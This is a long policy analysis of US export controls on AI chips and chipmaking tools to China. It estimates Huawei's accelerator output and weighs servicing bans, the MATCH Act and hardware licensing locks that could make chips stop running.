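To compare the two, one has to know how many accelerators come out of a wafer. In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI describes the Ascend 950, the company's main accelerator that year. It contains two processor dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 400 square millimetres each and does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100. Roughly 140 such dies fit on a wafer, but defects ruin many of them. If defects fall at random with an average density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* that escape them is

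yield = e^(−*DA*)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, a 400-square-millimetre die has a yield of about 35%, so a wafer gives 50 good dies, enough for 25 two-die accelerators. A thousand wafers a month would make 300,000 accelerators a year, equivalent to about 150,000 H100s.

The table assumes the tools take a year to install and adjust, run at half output in the second year and reach full output in the third. In the last row, foreign suppliers stop servicing the tools after two years, and output then falls by a fifth each year, which is a guess.

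| Total H100-equivalents so far | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment of chips | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Shipment of tools | 0 | 75,000 | 225,000 | 375,000 | 525,000 |
| Shipment of tools, no servicing after year 2 | 0 | 75,000 | 195,000 | 291,000 | 368,000 |

The equipment overtakes the H200s halfway through the third year. Equipment for 1,000 wafers a month probably costs a few hundred million dollars, while the H200s would cost $3.75 billion at $25,000 each.

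But the processors also need memory. Epoch AI expects Chinese suppliers to provide Huawei with enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 accelerators in 2026, fewer than this one shipment of tools would add each year. So a tool's value to China depends on which part of the production chain is limiting output at the time.

### Know-how

The yield formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much know-how is worth. If SMIC's engineers halved the defect density, the yield on the Ascend die would rise from 35% to 59%, and the same machines would make about two-thirds more accelerators.

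Much of this knowledge consists of process recipes, which specify the temperature, pressure, gas and timing for the hundreds of steps in making a chip. Toolmakers' engineers pass on some of it when they install a machine. The factory's own engineers learn the rest by running wafers and working out what went wrong.

SMIC still has a lot to learn about making advanced chips. Its 7-nanometre-class process, a generation that TSMC introduced in 2018, yields far fewer working dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents, according to Tom's Hardware. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips. But the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's newest accelerators had doubled in a year, to about 40%.

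People also carry know-how from one company to another. Liang Mong-song, who led SMIC's move into advanced chips, had spent about seventeen years at TSMC. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the type that prints the most advanced chips, according to testimony by Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, to the House select committee on China. Reuters, which first reported the prototype, said that former ASML engineers had worked on it. Washington could again order Americans to stop helping Chinese factories, as it did in October 2022, but their Chinese colleagues would still have the know-how they had gained.

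### What China makes now

SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 by 2027, according to The Decoder. Chan cites a Nikkei report that SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei aim to raise output from 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one or two years. He gives the 20,000 figure as yearly output, but it is probably monthly. Huawei would need about 43,000 wafers, at 25 accelerators per wafer, to make the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026.

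Those 43,000 wafers would be only 8% of a year's output at 45,000 a month, which suggests that something other than processors limits Huawei. Epoch AI thinks the limit is high-bandwidth memory, as do Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Chan thinks the bottleneck is advanced factories, as do Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. Both views could be right if Huawei gets its wafers first and smaller companies have to wait.

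Estimates of how many accelerators Huawei makes differ widely, even for a past year. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* (July 2025) contrasts an internal US government figure with much higher outside projections. 3DTested gives JP Morgan's forecasts.

| Estimate | Year | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, cited by Rhodium Group | 2025 | Ascend production capacity | 200,000 |
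| Others, cited by Rhodium Group | 2025 | Ascend output, including TSMC dies | 700,000 or more |
| JP Morgan | 2025 | Large dies from Chinese factories | 600,000–650,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | All finished Ascend accelerators | 800,000 |
| JP Morgan | 2026 | Large dies from Chinese factories | 800,000–850,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | All finished Ascend accelerators | 1.5 million |

Some of these figures count dies, while others count finished accelerators, which may contain two dies each. The figures also differ in how they treat foreign parts. Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, and Rhodium Group names a second front company, PowerAir. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Counting such chips as Chinese production would overstate what China could make alone.

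Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million accelerators for 2026 is equal to about 880,000 H100s, more than twice the CNAS estimate for the same year. At that rate, China's share of world computing power would be about 3.4% two years after imports stopped, instead of 2.6%. But about 430,000 of the accelerators are 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and another 80,000 are 950s that use smuggled foreign memory. Without those chips, Huawei's output would be equal to about 500,000 H100s.

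The stockpile is running out, so future output depends mostly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's production of high-bandwidth memory to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. An optimistic scenario puts the figure at 12 to 18 million in 2030.

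Huawei can partly avoid the shortage by using slower memory. Half of its 2026 accelerators are a version of the 950 designed for the stage of running a model when memory speed matters less. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned *Global Times*, reports that CXMT began mass production of a new generation of ordinary memory in September. It also reports that Huawei has brought its next accelerator forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

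### Foreign tools and Chinese substitutes

Chinese chip factories still buy most of their equipment abroad. The House select committee on China found that the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sold about $38 billion of it to China in 2024. Chinese-made machines made up about 35% of the tools installed in China in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). By value, their share of purchases was only about 23%, according to a Korean trade newspaper (이, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). One likely reason for the gap is that the most expensive machines are still foreign.

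China's progress varies considerably by type of tool. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found that Chinese companies were steadily gaining market share in etching, cleaning and deposition but remained weak in lithography. Nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by 14% to 49% in the first half of 2026, though Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, notes that their profit margins mostly did not improve. YMTC, which makes storage chips, wants 70% of its tools to be Chinese, but its most advanced products still depend on foreign tools, according to Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

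The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that China had started mass production of immersion lithography machines, which print through a film of water using deep ultraviolet light. These are the most advanced type of lithography machine China can legally import, and a factory can use them to make 7-nanometre chips by printing each layer several times.

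The first Chinese-made chipmaking machines should reach SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT in 2026, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). A month before news of these deliveries, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. That date may be too late, but the forecast hasn't yet been proved wrong. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML.

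China is further from making its own EUV machines. One Chinese company showed a prototype 15-watt light source in October 2026, while commercial machines use at least 250 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the light source is three to five years from mass production.

### The case for keeping China dependent

One argument for selling chips to China is that it would otherwise learn to do without American technology. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has argued that sales keep Chinese customers reliant on the company, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). In 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick said he wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". On this view, easing controls builds the dependence that would make reimposing them hurt,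 and imposing controls early wastes that leverage.

Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for using its chips, and moving to Huawei's equivalent is hard. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In an earlier article, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years whenever they could get them. Controls seem to have encouraged Chinese buyers to switch to domestic chips. Chan notes that Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese companies had 41% in 2025.

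Rhodium Group objects that China will build substitutes either way. If Washington relaxes its limits whenever Chinese chips improve, each improvement gives Beijing both better chips of its own and American chips it could not buy before. Tang and Tran add that strict conditions on sales may shorten China's dependence on American chips, because each new inspection or disclosure requirement gives buyers another reason to switch.

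The dependence argument is also much weaker for equipment than for chips. Chinese companies need Huawei's accelerators less if they can buy Nvidia's, but foreign tools let Chinese factories make more of Huawei's Ascend chips. Rhodium Group points out that Nvidia itself would want equipment controls to stay.

### Beijing's restraint

China's dependence on foreign chips reflects government policy as well as companies' preferences. Chinese companies would have bought every H20 and H200 on offer, but their government has stopped them. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in its next full quarter. That November, Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres, and the *Financial Times*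 reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

Beijing treated the H200 in much the same way. In July 2026 it agreed to limited purchases, and analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw these as a temporary remedy for a shortage of training chips. Officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 in total and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips. An earlier report, cited by Tang and Tran, described a 70:30 ratio linking Chinese and foreign purchases. When the first deliveries began in August, most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

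By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval, according to two people cited by Reuters (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October, which would cover only about 100,000 of them. If the 600,000 figure is right, China was refusing computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

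Chinese companies still wanted American chips. An H200 server cost about three times as much in mainland China in October 2026 as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that export rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. The dependence argument therefore describes the companies fairly well, but not the government, which has been willing to impose on them much of the shortage that reimposed controls would cause.

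The effect of reimposing controls depends heavily on how many chips Beijing would otherwise let in. China had 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, and Huawei produces another 880,000 a year. If Beijing allowed 200,000 imports a year, stopping them would reduce China's expected computing power by about 7% after one year. If it allowed 1.8 million, the pace of American approvals in early 2026, the reduction would be 40%.

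### Whether a guarantee would change this

A joint AI project could include a promise of a steady chip supply for China, and Beijing might then let its companies buy more. Washington's reversals over the H20 gave Beijing good reason for caution. But Beijing tolerated Nvidia's dominance before 2023, and it slightly relaxed its own limits on purchases in 2026, when the shortage of training chips became a problem.

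A guarantee would be less likely to end China's support for its own industry. In 2014, long before the American controls on AI chips, China planned to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Industry observers quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) say the shift to Chinese chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. The *Global Times*, which published the article, has an interest in telling Americans this, but the claim is supported by SMIC's record sales of $3.19 billion in the quarter to September, 91% of them to Chinese customers.

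The guarantee would also have to be conditional, so China would probably import more chips and build factories at the same time. If easing equipment controls had raised Chinese output to 3 million H100-equivalents a year, the 40% loss in the last example would fall to 27%.

### When relief on equipment becomes irreversible

Long delivery times would give Washington some time to reimpose controls. Leading foreign suppliers of etching, deposition and testing tools were quoting delivery times of up to 24 months in August 2026, according to *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge* (2026). A tool ordered on the first day of relief might arrive two years later, start production in the fourth year and reach full output in the fifth. Controls reimposed within the first two years would stop most of the equipment before it shipped. After four years, they would be too late to block anything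 China had ordered at the start. Washington would have less time if suppliers had machines in stock or moved Chinese buyers up the queue.

SMIC's record suggests that reimposed controls could probably keep a factory from advancing to the next generation of chips, but could not stop it making the chips it had already mastered. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022 with imported immersion machines, and the American, Japanese and Dutch controls of 2022 and 2023 did not stop it. It now makes a denser version of those chips and is adding capacity. But Epoch AI expects it to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030, because it has no EUV machines.

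How quickly relief becomes irreversible depends on the type. These are rough judgements:

| Relief | When most of its effect becomes irreversible |
|---|---|
| Training and process recipes | As soon as engineers have learned them |
| Tools for high-bandwidth memory | One to two years after delivery |
| Immersion lithography machines | One to two years after delivery |
| EUV machines | Partly on delivery, fully after several years of use |
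| Finished high-bandwidth memory | Each shipment on delivery, but the supply soon runs out |

Equipment for making memory would probably raise Chinese AI chip output soonest, if memory is the bottleneck. Selling the memory itself would be easier to reverse, because Huawei would need new deliveries every year to sustain the increase. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei could smuggle ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers provide in 2028, its output would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 11 million. Legal sales on that scale would have a similar effect.

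EUV machines would remove the limit that now holds SMIC back. Chinese engineers could also learn from a working machine before it made any chips, by comparing it with their own prototype. Chinese companies already make many etching and deposition tools, so lifting or reimposing controls on those would affect China's capabilities less.

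## Servicing, spare parts and software for installed chipmaking tools

Chipmaking tools need regular support from their manufacturers because parts wear out, settings drift and software needs updating. A Chinese factory could therefore keep every machine and still lose output if its suppliers withdrew that support. The guess used above, that output falls by a fifth each year without foreign servicing, could be much too high or too low. The true rate depends on which parts only foreign companies can supply and how quickly Chinese engineers learn to do the rest of the servicing.

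### What keeps a tool running

ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, station full-time staff in Chinese factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* These staff do scheduled maintenance, calibrate the machines and replace parts. Calibration is especially demanding in lithography because each layer of a chip must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres. After a major repair, engineers run test wafers before the factory uses the machine for production.

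The table gives a rough guide to the parts involved.

| Tool | What wears out or drifts | Hardest to obtain without foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Laser chambers, sensors, alignment | Lenses, wafer stages, light sources, control software |
| Etching | Rings and linings exposed to plasma | Chucks that hold the wafer, radio-frequency power supplies |
| Deposition | Heaters, valves, gas-distribution plates | Precision heaters, power supplies |
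| Inspection | Lamps, lasers, calibration | Detectors, optics, software that recognises defects |

Few of these parts come only from the toolmaker. The German company Zeiss makes ASML's lenses, and the lasers come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. Factories can buy simple items, such as the rings in an etching tool, from many suppliers. The toolmaker controls software more tightly, since it writes the updates and can restrict some diagnostic programs to its own engineers.

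### What would happen if service stopped

Installed tools would keep running at first. Within days, a factory would lose the toolmakers' engineers, remote help and software updates, and any half-installed tool would probably stand idle. Over the following months, the factory would use up its spare parts and leave some faults unrepaired, and poorer calibration would lower its yield. It would keep its process recipes and its own engineers' knowledge.

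Predictions of the damage vary widely. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the affected tools would be inoperable within a year, but itself expects Chinese factories to keep running. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports a servicing ban, estimates that a ban could make Huawei's existing lithography machines obsolete within a few years. None of these predictions is based on measured losses of output or yield.

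Spare parts account for much of the uncertainty. Suppose each lithography machine develops faults at random, on average once every two years, that only a foreign part can fix. Without spares, the share of machines still running after *T* years is e^(−*T*/2). But engineers could strip broken machines for parts. If each one supplied parts for two repairs, the factory would lose a machine only at every third fault.

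| Invented example: machines still running | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spare parts | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| Each broken machine supplies parts for two repairs | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| One year's stock of spare parts | 100% | 100% | 61% |

Withdrawing service would strengthen a chip ban by reducing the number of chips China makes for itself. In the earlier example where Chinese factories made 3 million H100-equivalents a year, stopping imports left China with 29% less computing power after two years than expected. If a loss of service also cut the factories' output by an average of 30% over that period, the shortfall would be 41%, about what a chip ban alone would have achieved if the factories had never expanded. The effect would be small in the first six months, when a 5% fall in output would raise the shortfall only from 15% to 17%.

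### The withdrawal of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS announced a ban on American citizens, permanent residents and companies helping China's advanced chip factories without a licence. The ban covered factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, the most advanced working memory, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. YMTC and SMIC both had such factories.

Companies reacted within days. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that KLA, which makes inspection tools, and Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition tools, were withdrawing staff from YMTC. They also suspended support for machines already installed there and stopped installing new ones. ASML told its American employees to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out which factories the rule covered, but its other staff could continue. BIS quickly gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year exemptions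 so that their Chinese factories would not lose support.

YMTC asked American employees in important technical jobs to leave, according to the *Financial Times*, and BIS added the company to the Entity List in December 2022. The market research firm TrendForce thought YMTC might have to abandon its main type of storage chip by 2024. But in October 2023 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found a new 232-layer YMTC chip that it considered the most advanced of its kind. The *Financial Times* reported that YMTC had raised billions of dollars in new capital as it adapted to the restrictions.

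SMIC warned in November 2022 that the rule would harm its operations. Ten months after the rule, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre-class processor from SMIC. Bloomberg later reported that SMIC had made the processor with tools it obtained from Lam Research and Applied Materials, another American company, before the rule took effect.

The two companies' experience suggests that an established Chinese factory can recover from the loss of American service in about a year. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a full withdrawal, because Dutch and Japanese engineers kept working, including on the lithography machines. BIS also eased the rule in October 2023 by exempting Americans who worked for ASML and other companies based in certain allied countries.

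A factory that has not yet mastered its process is far more vulnerable to losing service. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory company, was preparing for mass production when BIS put it on the Entity List in October 2018. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the *Financial Times* reported in January 2019 that the company would halt production in March. If China defected from a joint AI project, cutting off service would therefore do the most harm to factories that had only recently received their tools.

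### How Chinese factories could cope

Many of the people who service foreign tools in China would stay if the toolmakers left. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field engineers locally and that subcontractors do some of the work. A Chinese factory could hire the same engineers at higher pay, but it would still lose the specialists ASML sends from abroad for some difficult repairs.

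Parts would be a greater problem than labour. Chinese factories could stockpile them before a ban, as they did with memory and accelerators, or buy through companies in third countries. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Chinese factories had improved older ASML machines with components from the secondary market. Chinese suppliers could copy other parts, and ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible source of replacement lasers.

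According to ChinaTalk, a ban might simply speed up the switch to Chinese tools for etching and deposition, but China would have much less chance of replacing ASML's lithography machines if they failed, because it still makes very few of its own.

The toolmakers would also lose customers' trust. A customer in another country who saw ASML stop supporting working machines on a government's orders would have reason to train its own repair staff. It might also buy from a competitor, though competitors are easier to find for etching and deposition tools than for lithography tools.

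### Dutch licences

The Netherlands has required export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines since September 2023 and extended the requirement to two older models a year later. Dutch controls also cover software and technical knowledge for using the listed machines. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands disagreed about whether their nationals should service tools in China, and The Wire China reports that the American rules were the strictest.

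In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned not to renew some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China that expired at the end of the year. In principle, these licences worked like a snapback, since the government could end the service by letting them expire. But ChinaTalk wrote in 2026 that ASML could still service advanced machines in factories known to make advanced chips, so the service continued whatever happened to individual licences.

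### The MATCH Act

Congress is trying to close this gap with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. American toolmakers already cannot service China's advanced factories, and the bill would press the Netherlands and Japan to impose similar limits. If they refused, the United States would apply its own controls to Dutch and Japanese companies on the basis that their products contain American technology.

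The text has changed considerably since April:

| Version | Servicing at restricted factories | Time for allies to act |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced, 2 April 2026 | Licence required, with a policy of denial | 150 days |
| Offered for the defence bill, June 2026 | Licence required, with no explicit policy of denial | 240 days |
| As reported, 4 December 2026 | Licence required instead of an outright ban | 150 days |

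The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) defined servicing very broadly, including remote diagnosis, software updates, training, process adjustments and advice on good maintenance. The bill's sponsors narrowed it before the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the sponsors had dropped a countrywide restriction on one type of etching tool.

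The June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), may be stricter than its treatment of servicing suggests. It would require the U.S. government to prohibit exports of covered items to the restricted factories, including items from allies that had not acted, and its definition of those items is broad enough to include many spare parts. It also names wafer chucks, optics and lasers as components that officials must consider for countrywide controls. An engineer might therefore get a licence to repair a machine but have no legal way to bring the part. The amendment also requires officials to certify that they review servicing licences "under the same standard", but it does not make clear whether that means the presumption of denial that applies to exports.

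The bill was close to passing in early December. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

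The Dutch government strongly opposes the measure. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). A joint AI project would need Dutch help to reimpose controls on lithography, so even before China joined, a dispute over who decides what ASML may do there could weaken the threat to reimpose them.

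The House texts include a reimposition clause aimed at allies. If an ally adopts matching controls, Washington may lift its own controls on that country's exports. If American officials later determine that the ally has materially weakened its controls, they must restore the American ones within 60 days. As with the sanctions on Turkey, however, the countdown starts only when officials make that determination.

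The act would also limit what a president could offer China. ChinaTalk argues that no future administration could lift the core equipment controls without Congress, although both House texts would expire after five years. Under the reported December version, a president could offer licensed servicing more easily than new tools because approving it would not require a change in the law.

### Remote shutdown

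Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML could remotely disable EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, so the report is poor evidence that ASML could remotely disable the immersion machines in Chinese factories.

Even if ASML had that ability, a factory could try to protect itself by disconnecting its machines from outside networks, though it would then lose remote diagnosis. A government planning to rely on a shutdown command would also have to hide it from the engineers who work on the machines every day, or accept that they might find and remove it.

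### Service as a form of relief

Suppose the United States let its toolmakers resume servicing China's advanced factories, and the Netherlands and Japan promised to continue, but all three still withheld new tools. China would get more chips from the machines it already had. Most of the benefit would arrive month by month, as it did when Iran was allowed to sell oil, so suppliers could end it without having to recover any equipment.

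Reimposing controls would not fully reverse the relief. China would keep the accelerators its factories had made in the meantime, and its engineers would keep what they had learned from visiting specialists. Stocks of spare parts would also delay the effect of a cut-off. Suppliers could limit these problems by repairing machines without training Chinese staff or improving the factory's processes, and by withholding expensive parts until customers returned the worn ones. Repairing parts in China would make these measures less effective. ASML said in early 2025 that it would open a centre in Beijing to repair and reuse parts, which would save its customers time but could leave more of the necessary skills and components in China.

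The threat to withdraw servicing also loses value once a government carries it out. If the MATCH Act forced Chinese factories to maintain their machines alone for several years, those that kept running would have less to fear from a second withdrawal. Continued service keeps the factories more dependent, although Beijing could still pay for substitutes as a precaution, as it has done with tools.

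For now, servicing would add little to an offer meant to bring China into a joint project. Dutch and Japanese engineers already work in China's advanced chip factories, so the main new benefit would be American service, which YMTC and SMIC have managed without since 2022.

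## Chips whose permission to run can lapse

Accelerators need little of the regular support that keeps a chip factory running, so withdrawing service would do them little harm. Some researchers have proposed accelerators that need regular permission to run. In a design known as offline licensing, a chip runs at full power only while it holds a valid digital licence. If China left a joint AI project, its former partners would stop issuing licences, and the chips already in Chinese data centres would stop or slow down as their existing licences expired.

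### How a licence works

Kulp and colleagues at RAND (2024) and CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) both set out the idea. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version for existing chips. It relies on firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. A regulator signs licences with a private cryptographic key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which need not be secret.

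1. The chipmaker gives each chip a unique identity number and puts the regulator's public key in its firmware.
2. The owner requests a licence. The regulator signs a small file that names the chip, the licence number and the amount of use allowed.
3. The firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and the licence number. It then permanently records that number, so the owner cannot use the same licence twice.
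4. A meter counts down as the chip works. Petrie's example allows 10^15 clock cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner supplies another licence. A milder version could reduce its speed instead.

The regulator keeps issuing licences as long as the buyer complies, and software could handle most of the exchange. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

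### Location checks and remote shutdown

Public debate often mixes up offline licensing with two other mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it does | If the owner disconnects the chip | Support in current chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Shows roughly where a chip is | The check fails, but the chip keeps running | Nvidia offers software for it |
| Remote shutdown | Stops a chip on command | The command never arrives, so the chip keeps running | Nvidia denies that its chips have it |
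| Offline licensing | Stops a chip when its licence runs out | The chip stops once its licence runs out | The H100 appears to have the security features it needs, but no licensing firmware |

One kind of location check measures how quickly a chip answers signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its answers with a private key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

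Location checks help against smuggling, but they would do little after a Chinese defection, because chips sold to China under a joint project would be at their declared locations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a combination of the two ideas, in which a chip limits its own functions if it moves to an unauthorised area. It presents such features as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as a replacement for export controls.

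Remote shutdown fails if the owner blocks outside signals to the chip. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that the chip has to stop by default, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. Offline licensing is therefore a snapback built into hardware, because the chips stop if the governments that issue licences disagree or do nothing.

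### The effect on the bite

In the base example, China holds 4 million H100-equivalents when controls return. Suppose 2.5 million of these are imported chips that need licences, and the rest are Chinese-made or older chips that do not. If the licences lapse at once, China has 2 million H100-equivalents after six months instead of the 5.5 million it expected, which raises the bite from 18% to 64%.

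| Invented example | Bite after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports stop | 18% | 29% | 40% |
| Imports stop and all 2.5 million licences lapse | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| The same, but only half the licensed chips stop | 41% | 46% | 53% |
| All lapse, but China unlocks the chips after nine months | 64% | 29% | 40% |

The third row would also apply if every chip dropped to half speed when its licence ran out.

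Licensing would therefore have most of its effect in the early months, when ordinary reimposition is weakest. By Gan's square-root rule for research speed, Chinese researchers would fall about ten weeks behind in the first six months, instead of nine days. China could also no longer fully protect research by taking chips from commercial services. On Gan's figures, even if China shut those services down, research would have about a third less computing power than planned after a 64% loss.

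Under licensing, China would also gain little by stockpiling chips. Any chips it bought early because it planned to leave, or received before the other members discovered a violation, would lose their permission to run along with the rest. Slow detection would therefore delay China's loss but not reduce it.

China might stockpile licences instead. Petrie's 2024 design requires each chip to prove that it has used its old licences before the regulator issues more. In the 2025 design, each licence is issued in response to a random number that the chip has just generated, which makes licences hard to save for later.

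The 64% figure assumes that nobody in China has unlocked the chips and that the licences are short. If the licences lasted six months and their expiry dates were evenly spread, half the chips would still be running after three months, and the bite would then be 37% instead of 63%. Short licences may be difficult to provide on existing chips. Petrie thinks a chip might have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences. If a chip could record 20 licences over a five-year life, each would have to last about three months. If it could record 200, each could last nine days.

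### Whether the lock would hold

The most serious weakness of licensing is that the buyer has physical possession of the chip. CNAS distinguishes settings where an owner might tamper in secret from those where it would tamper openly. While China belonged to a joint project, it would have to tamper in secret, so chips that permanently showed marks of tampering might be enough, because inspectors could look for the marks. After leaving, China could expel the inspectors and work on the chips openly, so licensing would have to resist tampering without the help of inspections when it was most needed.

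CNAS notes that commercial security features are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. It estimated that leading companies could harden them enough in 18 months to four years. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip, each controlling an essential operation. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. But Petrie mainly considers attacks by a secret non-state group with perhaps $1 billion, and treats a government attacking the chips openly as a harder, "ambitious" case.

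A chipmaker could also sign and release faulty firmware, which owners could exploit indefinitely by never installing the correction. Nvidia has already had trouble enforcing a limit on its chips. In 2021 it restricted how fast some of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model. In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining company, announced that its software had defeated the limit on most of the others. Petrie considers licensing simpler than the mining limit, because the chip does not have to identify what kind of task it is doing. But China would have much more to gain from breaking the licensing than miners had from breaking the mining limit.

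The regulator's private key needs protection too. A thief could use it to issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, the chips would eventually stop working for good. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

Adding a lock to chips already in use would be difficult without the owner's help. A firmware update could in principle add licensing to an H100, but the owner would have to install it and permanently block the older version. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. Neither condition would matter much to someone with smuggled chips, who has no warranty and buys outside the licensing system.

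Researchers have also proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would pair each accelerator with a secure processor that could check the accelerator's work and limit its connections to other chips. Both would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. China would have to hand over its accelerators for the retrofit, which it might agree to as a condition of joining the project but would be unlikely to accept when leaving.

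Companies have made more visible progress on location checks than on licensing. Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. By November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Petrie estimated in 2024 that a trial version of licensing firmware would take about three months and a more robust version would take six, but no major chipmaker has announced either.

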